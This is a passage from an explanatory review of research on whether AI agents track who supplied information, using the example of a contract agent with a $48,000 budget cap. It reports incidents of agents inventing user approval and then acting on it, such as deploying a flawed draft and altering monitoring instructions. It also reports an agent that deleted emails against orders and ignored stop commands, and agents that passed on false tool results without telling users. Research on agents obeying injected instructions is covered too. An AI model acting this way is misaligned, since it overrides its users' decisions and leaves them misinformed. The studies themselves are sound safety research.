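SleepGate has a deeper problem for the contract agent because it treats a later entry that resembles an earlier one as its replacement. The vendor's $52,000 comes after the user's $48,000 cap and concerns the same renewal, so a system trained this way might suppress the cap. Training a model to prefer the latest value helps only when the later source has the authority to change the earlier value.

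### What the results predict for the user's cap

A budget cap that the user states once and never changes is like the first value in Chattaraj and Raj's test. Their averages suggest that a model would almost always recall it after 50 competing values, but would miss it about a quarter of the time after 100. The risk is probably lower for a single question to a recent model, since their models had to report 46 values at once. The risk also depends on how the documents describe their prices. GPT-4o made no errors in Guo and colleagues' test when the updates belonged to another record. An email that gives "our price" as $52,000 should therefore do less harm than one that refers to "your budget of $52,000", which offers a new value for the cap itself.

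A late correction is like the last value. If the user raises the cap from $48,000 to $50,000 on the second day, the new figure competes with only one old value, and most models handle that well. But the agent will probably have repeated the old figure in its plans, notes and draft emails, and Guo and colleagues found that such repetition matters for weaker models. When they moved a reminder of an old value, clearly described as out of date, from far back in the conversation to just before the question, the share of old answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave none in either position. An agent running on a small model may return to $48,000 because of its own notes.

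None of these tests covers the hardest part of the contract task, because they vary the order of the values but not who supplied them. Wang and Sun put every value into one message, from one source, in the same form, as did Chattaraj and Raj. Guo and colleagues spread the values over many turns, but every change carried the same authority, and the newest value was always right. A model could score perfectly on all of these tests and still write "your limit of $52,000" when that is the vendor's figure, because it is the latest price in the context.

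## Can a model tell who supplied a piece of information?

To avoid mistaking the vendor's $52,000 for the user's limit, a model has to identify which of them gave the figure. Ranjan and colleagues tested the simplest form of this problem, in which the only possible sources are the user and the model itself. In half the trials, the user gave a pair of related words, such as "bed" and "pillow", and the model copied the second. In the other half, the user gave only the first word and the model generated a related one. The model then had to classify the second word as coming from outside or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

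The experiments used six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. None was a frontier model, meaning one of the leading companies' strongest systems, so the results may not apply to the models that run most long tasks.

When the source question came immediately, every model identified its own words perfectly. Accuracy on the user's words ranged from 48% to 100%, and most errors began earlier, when the model wrote a different word instead of copying the user's. The smallest Gemma did this in 63% of trials when it had to do everything in a single reply. An agent that copied the user's $48,000 as $45,000 would have the same problem, because the figure in its notes would be partly the user's and partly its own.

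### After a delay

In the second experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before answering any source questions. Without feedback on their answers, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the user's words and 38% of their own. The 76% overstates their ability to recognize the user's words, because they also credited 62% of their own words to the user. Their average accuracy across the two kinds of word was 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

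Signal detection theory offers a way to separate real discrimination from a habit of giving one answer:

d′ = z(own words called "own") − z(user's words called "own")

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A model that answers "the user" equally often whether or not the user supplied the information gets a d′ of zero. Most of the models scored close to zero. The exception was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, which scored 2.0 on the shorter conversations and 1.6 on the longer ones. A d′ of 2 means about 84% correct for a model that doesn't favor either answer. Llama 4, the largest of the six, did no better than much smaller models on several measures.

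The delay consisted only of more text, so the original exchange should still have been available to reread. However, Ranjan and colleagues left each model's context length at the default of the software that ran it. If any of the longer conversations exceeded that default, the earliest pairs would have been cut, and some of the errors would reflect missing text.

Telling the models after each answer whether they had been right brought accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of word. However, the smallest Gemma began to answer the wrong way round, with a d′ of −0.95 in the shorter conversations. Llama 3.3 became slightly more accurate in those conversations, but its confidence ratings became misleading, tending to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Across all the models, confidence after a delay was almost the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Software that rechecked a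 source only when the model expressed doubt would therefore miss most of the mistakes.

Without feedback, the models shared people's bias towards crediting the outside source, but agents also make the opposite mistake. *XYEval* (2026) examined agents whose users had given them misleading advice, and found that phrases such as "I think" more than doubled and that the agents presented the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis. First-person wording doesn't prove that the agent lost track of the source, since people who accept advice also restate it as their own view. But an agent that writes "I think we should stay under $48,000" has recorded the user's limit as its own opinion, which it may later revise.

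*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test in which frontier models judged whether someone had tampered with their earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55% to 68%, where guessing would score 50%.

A model can also react to the source of a text without reporting it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 read answers to the same 20 questions written by itself and by four other models. At each word they measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain what comes next. Llama was more certain when reading its own answers, and even more certain when those answers carried the assistant's role tag. Each of the other models was also most certain when reading its own text. The gap grew with model size and was absent both in models of about 2 billion parameters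 and in Llama's base version, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When the researchers asked models outright whether part of a reply had come from elsewhere, the models could often tell, but they used a different internal mechanism to do so. A model's ability to answer a direct question about a source is therefore weak evidence of how it responds to sources while it works.

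### Measuring the role inside the model

Ye and colleagues looked for the source in the model's internal state, because a wrong answer can't show whether the model failed to register the source or registered it and ignored it. Their instrument, the role probe, takes four steps:

1. Collect ordinary web text that doesn't come from conversations, about 1,250 passages for each model.
2. Wrap each passage in each of five role tags: system, user, the model's private reasoning, assistant and tool.
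3. Run the model on all the versions, record its internal state at every token, and train a linear classifier to predict the role from that state. The wording is identical under every tag, so the classifier can learn only what the tag changes.
4. Apply the classifier to new text whose style and tag disagree.

For each token, the classifier gives a probability for every role. The probability of "user" is the token's Userness:

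Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

where hₜ is the model's internal state at token t.

In a check on a short, correctly tagged conversation about gardening, the probe scored the model's reasoning as 85% reasoning, the user's messages as 3%, and the model's replies as 5%. With every tag removed, the model's reasoning still scored 83%. With the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% reasoning and 2% user. Although the probe had learned from tags alone, its scores followed the style of the text when style and tags conflicted.

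Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 real conversations and four open models. When they put user-style text inside tool tags, its Userness was still 76% to 88%, and the probability of "tool" never passed 20%. If the models had relied on the tags, Userness would have dropped to about zero.

To test whether Userness predicts behaviour, researchers had an agent summarize web pages containing an instruction from someone other than the user, which the agent should have ignored. Over 1,000 attempts, they measured the instruction's Userness before the agent wrote anything. The agent obeyed 2% of the instructions in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. This is the best reason to think that the probe picks up something the model uses.

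System text also registered less as system text the further it was from the start of the context, and adding more system tags did not help. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why long system instructions lose their priority.

The psychologists' account of source monitoring, in which people infer sources instead of storing labels, therefore fits models better than their role tags would suggest. The contract agent should be fairly unlikely to mistake the rival's price list for the user's words, since a table of figures reads nothing like a request. But an email from the vendor that says "let's keep this under $52,000, and go for three years if we can" reads much like a message from the user. Ye and colleagues measured whether agents obeyed instructions, though, and it is still unknown whether high Userness also leads a model to attribute a plain fact to the user.

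Their evidence covers four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and rests on the assumption that a linear classifier can capture how a model represents roles. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), by other researchers, is a partial check that rebuilt the probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model and used them to tell planted instructions from harmless text. The scores ran from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a weaker signal than the original results might suggest, but the rebuilt probes measured how closely text inside user messages resembled system text, which is different from measuring Userness inside tool results.

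Yu and colleagues apply a similar idea to the overlap between a model's training data and a retrieved document. They compare the model's internal state with and without the document, and a large difference suggests that the model drew on it. They present this as a diagnostic signal that others could build on, but don't call it a way to verify sources.

### Messages the user never sent

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases in which Claude Code replied to itself as though it were the user. In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked it to preview a draft article and list the five worst errors in it. It found five bad typos and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer questioned this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the second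 case, it asked whether to continue a search for cheap flights, answered "That's enough, thanks!", and added, still as the user, that it would check one of the routes by hand.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a Reddit thread in which Claude wrote an instruction to shut down a rented H100, an expensive AI processor, and then attributed it to the user. In another user's transcript, the agent asks whether to commit its progress and takes its own question as approval. The LessWrong post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* reports that agents left to monitor training runs wrote messages headed "Human" between checks and then carried them out. Some of these messages changed the monitoring instructions. The post and its comments describe the fault in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

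Dwyer at first blamed the harness, the software that runs the loop around the model, and suspected that it labelled the model's internal messages as the user's. If so, Claude would have been correctly reading a mislabelled context when it insisted "that was your message". After the second article was widely read, Dwyer added that people had seen similar behaviour in other interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. A fault in Claude Code could not have caused those cases. Several of these people had noticed the behaviour in long conversations, near the context limit.

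The other explanation is that the model is at fault. The most likely text to follow "Want me to commit this?" is an answer. Normally the model ends its turn with a special token, and the software then stops it and waits for the user. If the model instead writes the answer as ordinary text in its own turn, the software doesn't stop it. At the next step the model reads the answer back, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that it can take text in a user's style as the user's, whatever the tag. They tested this with tool tags, so extending it to the assistant's own turn is a plausible guess.

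The clearest evidence comes from Cursor, a rival coding tool, whose staff investigated a case. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a forum report from May 2026, describes a conversation with Claude Opus 4.7 that contained replies the user had never typed, including "I choose B" in Chinese. The staff confirmed two faults. Cursor's software was adding a message that told the model to continue even when its reply was complete, and the model was repeating the markers that Cursor used to wrap the user's messages, which made its own text look like real user messages. The staff later reported that the first fault was much less common in newer versions and that they were still tracking the second. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Max and thinking, started hallucinating*, an earlier report on the same forum, describes an older Claude model answering imagined replies until the user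 pressed stop.

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly explained the Claude Code reports. The Claude Code changelog lists a related bug, now fixed, in which messages that a user typed while viewing a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) were "misattributed to the parent AI". So the software has mislabelled who said what at least once, although in that case it credited the user's words to the machine. In an engineering post about other complaints, Anthropic described a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, leaving Claude with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic listed the symptoms as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

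Deleting a model's reasoning could still make it harder for the model to tell who supplied a piece of information. Traces of mental work help people recognize their own thoughts. A model's nearest equivalent is its written reasoning, which many systems discard when the user sends a new message. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in a note published with the LessWrong discussion, older Claude models lose the reasoning from earlier turns and newer ones keep it by default. However, the writer's informal tests suggested that Claude Code drops it even with newer models. An agent that has lost its reasoning sees "Please deploy" without the thinking that led to it.

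None of these reports includes a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Dwyer saw the fault several times in one day and then not for months, and pointed out that people may notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something harmful. Most of the evidence is screenshots, which can't establish the cause because they show what the interface displayed, not the tags the model received. One LessWrong commenter worried about a more serious version, in which invented user permission lets a model take a shortcut without appearing to disobey.

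### First-hand and second-hand reports

Sources can also report what other sources said. Suppose the vendor writes that the user's manager mentioned a ceiling of $55,000. The email is real and the manager may have said this, but the agent has it only secondhand. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether twelve models can distinguish such reports from firsthand ones, and whether the difference affects what they write.

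In the first part, a witness tells a second person about an event, who tells a third, and so on for up to six steps. The model labels how each person came to know the fact: by seeing it, by hearing it from the witness, or by hearing it from someone who had only heard it. Four models made no mistakes and Gemini 2.5 Flash made one. Two open models made the more cautious error of treating first-hand reports as hearsay. The remaining five treated hearsay as first-hand testimony, the error that would lead an agent to attribute the contents of the vendor's email to the user.

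A plain list of who told whom stopped GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from calling relayed reports first-hand. GPT-4o-mini still made this mistake on 41 of 60 relayed reports. GPT-4o did worse with the list, falling from a perfect score on ordinary sentences to 25% at the sixth step.

In the second part, each model read five web pages about an invented fact, such as the founding date of a fictional town. In 100 scenarios, every page ultimately depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous post whose writer admitted to guessing. In 96 matched scenarios, independent records supported the same fact. A separate model judged whether each answer presented the fact as established.

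The pages in these scenarios differed in wording as well as in their links, so Jiao and colleagues added a stricter test. They wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two citations, so the pages relied on either one shared origin or two independent ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that presented the fact as established.

| Model | One weak source | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
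|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
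| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |

Five models were almost never misled by the weak source, but only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers sharply when the citations alone changed. Haiku and Sonnet had been responding to how the weak source described itself. The six models misled most often cited agreement among sources in 79% of the answers that called the fact established. An agent's own files can create the same false impression of agreement. If the agent wrongly records "user wants three years" in a plan, a draft email and a summary, all three mentions can come from a single mistake.

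The test material is artificial. Opus drafted the scenarios and GPT-5.5 screened them, and both models were also tested. The split between the two groups held when other models wrote the scenarios, at least for all the commercial models. Every bundle also showed which page cited which, but real web pages and emails often omit this.

Some models could identify the source correctly but didn't use that information in their answers. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognized 97 of the 100 weak cases. When it summarized the pages and then answered from that summary alone, 76 of its 100 answers presented the claim as established. Adding its own verdict to the summary as a separate field reduced that to 3. GPT-4o-mini got 22 of 30 cases wrong when it had the pages and a full map of the citations, but none wrong when it was given the verdict.

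The answering models followed the verdict whether or not it was right. Jiao and colleagues gave four models verdicts from a deliberately weak model, which had mistaken 41 of the weak cases for independent evidence. The four models presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 answers based on those mistaken verdicts, and in none of the 236 answers based on correct ones.

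## What does an agent do when the user and a retrieved source disagree?

The user decides the cap, the preferences and the approval rule, so if a vendor's email refers to "your budget of $52,000", the agent should at most ask whether the cap has changed. But for the expiry date, the signed contract's 31 May is better evidence than the user's 30 June.

Users are usually a better source than documents for facts about their own circumstances, such as how many of their staff still use a piece of software, even when the vendor's records show another number. An agent that always sided with the documents might buy software for staff who left last year.

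### Weighing two claims

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and the user and a document give opposite answers. Suppose also that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and that a mistake by one source makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The user is right about questions of this kind with probability p, and the document with probability q. Then:

odds that the user is right = p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)

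The numerator is the chance that the user is right and the document wrong, and the denominator is the chance of the reverse. These are the only two possibilities, because exactly one of two opposite answers is true.

A user may say that their company no longer has an office in Leeds when an old web page lists one. If the user is 98% reliable about this and the page 70%, the odds are 0.98 × 0.30 to 0.02 × 0.70, or 21 to 1 in the user's favour. A user may also say that a contract doesn't expire in May when the signed copy shows that it does. If the user is 60% reliable about contract dates and the signed copy 95%, the odds are 0.60 × 0.05 to 0.40 × 0.95, or about 13 to 1 in favour of the signed copy.

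The two answers are seldom equally likely before the agent weighs the sources. If the vendor's contracts end in June four times as often as in May, the agent should multiply the odds favoring the user's date by four, which reduces the odds favoring the contract's date to about 3 to 1. The agent should also consider the harm each mistake would do. Working to 31 May when the true date is 30 June does little harm, while the opposite mistake misses the deadline, so the agent can plan for 31 May and mention the discrepancy.

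An agent whose notes read only "Leeds office: closed" and "Leeds office: open" cannot do either calculation, because it has no basis for choosing p and q. If it attributes each note to the wrong source, it will favour the wrong answer by 21 to 1.

### Changing only the stated source

If a model takes account of sources, changing a claim's source should sometimes change what the model does. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* with 450 tasks, each asking for an agent's next action, such as exchanging items in an online order. The context held eight pieces of information, including the user's current request, trusted records, outdated memories and notes from outsiders.

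The choice of tool was checked separately from two of the details the agent had to fill in, because a source may be a valid basis for deciding one but not the other. For example, an outdated address in an email agent's memory has no bearing on whether to send an email, but it could lead the agent to email the wrong person.

In the main experiment, Liao and colleagues added a claim to the context, preceded by a short statement that its source was either trusted and current or untrusted and external. The claim's wording and position were the same in both versions. Some claims supported the right action, and others competed with it, such as a note that the customer wanted to cancel the order rather than exchange the items.

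Across five open models, switching a claim's source changed the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases when the claim competed with the right action and in 1.7% when the claim supported it. The first rate ranged from 0.8% for the smallest Qwen model to 15% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The models made errors in 6.7% of cases without a competing claim, 12.2% with a trusted one and 9.5% with an untrusted one. Labeling the competing claim untrusted removed about half of the extra errors, so the models discounted it only in part. When the label changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong.

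Liao and colleagues found much the same proportion in a finer measure, which picks up influence too weak to change the final choice:

support = Σ [log qₜ − log(1 − qₜ)]

Here qₜ is the probability the model gives each successive token of the right answer. A trusted rival lowered this score by 2.08 on average, and an explicitly untrusted rival lowered it by 1.10. All these tests included a written policy on which sources count. Untrusted rivals led to errors in 9.5% of cases with the policy and 14.9% without it.

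Another experiment gave the agent the same task three times for each piece of valid evidence: with everything present, with that piece removed, and with that piece and all competing unauthorized evidence removed. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, the agent was right the first time, wrong the second and right again the third. In one case, the user had authorized two bags for a flight, but the context also contained an outdated preference for four. The agent, a small Qwen model, chose two bags with everything present, four without the user's authorization, and two again once the old preference was also removed. The agent would be in the same position as in the second run if a summary of the contract task dropped the $48,000 cap but kept the vendor's "your budget of $52,000".

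Liao and colleagues warn that these percentages come from a stress test and are not rates for deployed agents. They deliberately put authorized and unauthorized information side by side in every task, and some prompts with missing evidence no longer had a single right answer. The source marker was also a line of text, whereas a real search result arrives through a tool.

The labels involved judgment, and people can also disagree about which evidence may settle a decision. Three outside annotators sorted a sample of the evidence into the same four categories. Their exact agreement was 67%, and their final labels matched the original ones 79% of the time.

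The audit treats the user's current request and trusted records as equally authorized, so it cannot show which a model would follow if they conflicted.

### Does the user's word carry extra weight?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user more than the evidence justifies. A sycophantic agent would follow the user's 30 June deadline even if the signed contract gave a different date. Study results differ on how far this bias extends to conflicts between the user and other sources.

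In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models exam questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer. Depending on the prompt, the wrong answer was the user's own belief or came from an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, several experts or a lookup tool the model had called.

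The models followed the user more often than the acquaintance, but they followed the apparently expert sources far more often than the user. The tool's answer had a particularly strong effect, and in most models the effect was nearly as strong when the user merely reported that answer. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, the models that changed their answer usually sided with the source, often by a large margin.

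Shapira and colleagues found that a user's mistaken belief affected the models' answers about as much when the models were told that only a private grader would see the answer as when they were told the user would. If the models agreed with users in order to please them, they should have agreed less when the user could not see the answer. A control task confirmed that the models understood who would read the answer and could act on it.

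Shapira and colleagues see sycophancy as too much of a useful trait, the readiness to revise an answer in response to new information. They varied the stated accuracy of a source from 20% to 50% to 90%, and the models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. The odds formula requires a change in that direction, but the researchers use the formula as a standard for judging models and do not assume that models calculate it.

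Reducing excessive deference can also reduce useful deference. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. In half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion was correct, so Opus also rejected corrections it should have accepted. System prompts that warned against deferring to the user, without mentioning any other source, also made the models less willing to follow experts.

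The link also appears in two small open models. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their scores on general tests barely changed. So a developer who trains an agent to resist a user's mistaken date may also make it less likely to accept the correct date from a signed contract.

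In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two versions of a fact about an invented person, place or organization, with each version attributed to an invented source. Most models favored versions attributed to government agencies or newspapers over those attributed to named individuals or social media accounts.

Repeating the less credible version could reverse that preference. Even when the prompt offered "Can't be answered" as an option, most of the models usually picked one of the two versions. The individuals in this study were strangers, not the user, but a vendor who mentions $52,000 in twenty emails could gain from the same weakness.

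### Users who dispute the evidence

Other experiments found that users had much more power to override what a model was reading. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 770 claims from two US government climate assessments. The assessments rate confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low, and the models had to reproduce the rating.

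Several models were least accurate when the user contradicted the correct rating and said that researchers shared the user's view. This pressure cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 53% to 4% when the prompt included only the claim being rated. The table gives accuracy under the same pressure as Koneru and colleagues added more of the assessment to the prompt.

| Model | Claim only | With the evidence | With research gaps added | With the reasons for the rating added |
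|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 38% | 36% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 27% | 29% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27% | 17% | 12% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 24% | 19% | 50% |

Evidence helped the first two models but harmed Gemma and Llama until the last step. Stating what scientists don't yet know seems to have made it easier for those two to agree with the user. The results in the last column are the most worrying, because the reasons for the rating use the same confidence scale that the models had to choose from. The prompt often nearly gave the answer, yet the four models still missed it 41% to 53% of the time.

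These results overstate the effect of the user's belief alone. The example prompts end with "Please rate it accordingly," so a model that gave the wrong rating may have been obeying an instruction. The user also cited researchers, and Shapira and colleagues found that credible support moves models most. A steady score also doesn't always mean that a model resisted pressure. The smallest Gemma scored 54% with and without the user's objection, but 54% of the claims are labeled "high", and the model may have given that answer nearly every time.

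An earlier study, *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), tested conflicts between the user's knowledge and a retrieved database and found that models gave too much weight to the user's side.

Mistakes matter more when an agent can act. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes 93 customer-service tasks in which a simulated user gives an email address that matches an account but a name that does not. The agent must question the mismatch before revealing or changing anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 73% of the tasks, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash in 51%, and gpt-oss-120b in 12%. The agents caught completely different names no more often than similar ones, which suggests that they often failed to compare the names at all. An agent that skips the comparison accepts the user's claimed identity without deciding to trust the user.

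In another task, the database marked a contact's phone number as no longer in use. Some models noticed this at first but gave way when the user insisted on the number, including GPT-5.1, which then used it. The user is entitled to decide whom the agent contacts, but their insistence does not affect whether the number works.

### False results from tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite danger, that an agent accepts whatever it retrieves. They gave 14 models a web search tool, an assistant model that summarized documents, and a code executor, and altered what each tool returned. In the search tests, they replaced the right answer with one the model could easily confuse with it, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one.

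The models repeated the false search answer 68% of the time, and 56% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. They repeated an unrelated answer, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, in 13% of cases. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 took a smaller version of the test and repeated the plausible false answers about half the time.

An agent is often right to prefer a search result to its training data, particularly for facts that change. But the fact that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth will not change. All 14 models could name Laika, yet several named another animal after reading the altered search results.

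In these tests, the tool results conflicted with the model's own knowledge, and the user made no claim. To see whether the channel mattered, Yang, Song and colleagues gave six of the models the same false content as a tool result, as information from the user, or under a heading for background material. The table shows how often the false content reached the final answer.

| Altered content | Tool result | From the user | Under a heading |
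|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75% | 77% | 83% |
| Summaries by another model | 39% | 37% | 37% |
| Output of executed code | 40% | 2% | 4% |

For search results and summaries, whether the content came from the user or a tool made almost no difference. The model strongly preferred the tool only for code, and part of that gap may come from the set-up, since the three versions also differed in which tools the model could use and how the exchange unfolded.

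The evidence does not show that agents generally favour either the user or retrieved text. Shapira and colleagues found that frontier models tended to favour the better-supported source, while Koneru and colleagues found that small models deferred to users who pressed them and cited experts. In the search and summary tests, it hardly mattered whether the user or a retrieved source supplied a claim. If a user merely states a belief about an expiry date and a tool returns another date, the agent will probably use the tool's date. The user is more likely to mislead the agent by claiming that a lawyer backs the wrong date.

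The user may never learn that there was a conflict, whichever side the agent follows. Only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results carried a warning, or 1.5% excluding one unusually cautious model. The models had sometimes noticed the problem: in runs where two Qwen models passed on a false result from the code tool, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, and in most of those runs it also contained the correct number.

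Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied conflicting instructions rather than facts, and also found that models rarely disclosed the conflict. They searched the replies of 14 open models for keywords that suggest hedging or a mention of the conflict. Of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.9% contained such keywords.

### Conflicts with no single answer

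Sometimes an agent should not choose a side. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 cases for *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* in which the saved information about a user leaves a question open. In 227 of them, sources contradict each other and nothing establishes which is more reliable. In one of these, the user wants to know which documents to gather for an insurance claim, but the written policy conflicts with a spoken exception from someone whose authority is unclear.

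Five models received all the relevant information. Two other models then scored each reply from 0 to 4 on five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for what was missing, and staying faithful to the record. Replies averaged about 12 out of 20 on the conflicts between sources. Every model did worst at asking for missing information. The models could often describe a contradiction, but then gave advice as though it didn't exist or failed to ask the question that would have resolved it.

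In tests, a fixed rule that ranks sources, for example by always putting official records first, chose a winner in all 227 source conflicts, although the cases were built so that no ranking could settle them. A fixed rule of always asking avoids false certainty but delays help that the agent could safely give.

In the paper's method, the model first chooses whether to commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, wait, or suggest a reversible trial, and then writes its reply. It is meant to choose the least cautious option that the evidence supports, and to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o improved with this method, while Gemini 3.1 Pro improved in some respects and got worse in others. The test does not measure whether models lean towards the user, because neither side is right in these cases.

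The contract task has both kinds of conflict. An agent can provisionally work to 31 May, since an early start is easy to undo, but it should ask before doing anything that touches the rule against signing. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, a 2026 benchmark, found that models treat such limits unevenly. It set users' saved preferences against "skills", written procedures that developers supply to an agent. Depending on the model and the type of conflict, agents followed the developer's procedure in 28% to 97% of the runs with a clear outcome.

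The models differed most over permissions, where a procedure called for an irreversible action that the user had forbidden. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b respected the user's limit in 72% of those runs and followed the procedure in the other 28%. This was the best result for users anywhere in the benchmark.

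## What happens to the user's statements when a long history is summarized?

An agent can weigh the user's statements against a vendor's email only while both are in its context, and compaction can remove the user's statements. In the contract task, the user gives the $48,000 cap and the rule against signing in the first message, so the software summarizes them before almost anything else.

### From the trigger to the rebuilt context

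Compaction starts when the context passes a set size. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, the default is 90% of the model's context window. Amazon's documentation for the Claude models gives a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, starts at 750,000 tokens if the model can read a million, according to its documentation. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer method in which the developer's program decides when to ask for a summary.

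The software then sends the older history to a model, usually the one doing the task, with a prompt to summarize it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, print the prompt they used in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Five of its six items cover what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, and the reasons for important technical decisions. The other covers the user's wishes: "Key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

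The summarizing model may not receive the whole history. OpenClaw gives it at most 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. When the history is longer, the newest messages take half of that space, the user's older messages a quarter, and the oldest messages a tenth. OpenClaw trims each older user message to 2,000 characters, which is more than enough for the cap and the approval rule.

The summary is short no matter how long the history is. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three combinations of model and prompt on histories of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the summaries stayed between about 300 and 860 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the history was on average 182 times as long as its summary.

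Some text is kept out of the summary. Anthropic lets developers keep the last few turns word for word. OpenClaw keeps recent messages and carries a length-limited copy of the user's current request through repeated compactions. OpenAI's practice is less clear. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes documentation that promised to keep every earlier user message word for word and replace the rest with an encrypted item. OpenAI's guide says only that the result can include items from the earlier context, and OpenClaw's documentation warns that the service need not keep every user message. A developer who relied on the older promise could lose the cap.

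Finally, the software rebuilds the context from the system prompt, the summary and whatever it kept. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also reloads some files from disk, including the project's main instruction file. A rule that the user wrote in that file comes back in full, while a rule typed into the chat depends on how the summary records it. The complete conversation often stays on disk, as it does in OpenClaw, but an agent has little reason to search it for a limit that is no longer in its context.

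### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. The request ended "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails anyway. The blogger Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts, including a screenshot that shows Yue writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within two minutes while the agent carried on. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

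The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost the instruction in the process. Goldman (2026) reported the story that day in the *Fortune* article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

The explanation of the cause comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. The screenshot shows the agent's commands but not the summary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue says she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand, but admits she may have missed one and had not worked that part out. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored three orders to stop, since those came after the compaction. The software may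 not have passed them to the model until the running job had finished, but this is a guess.

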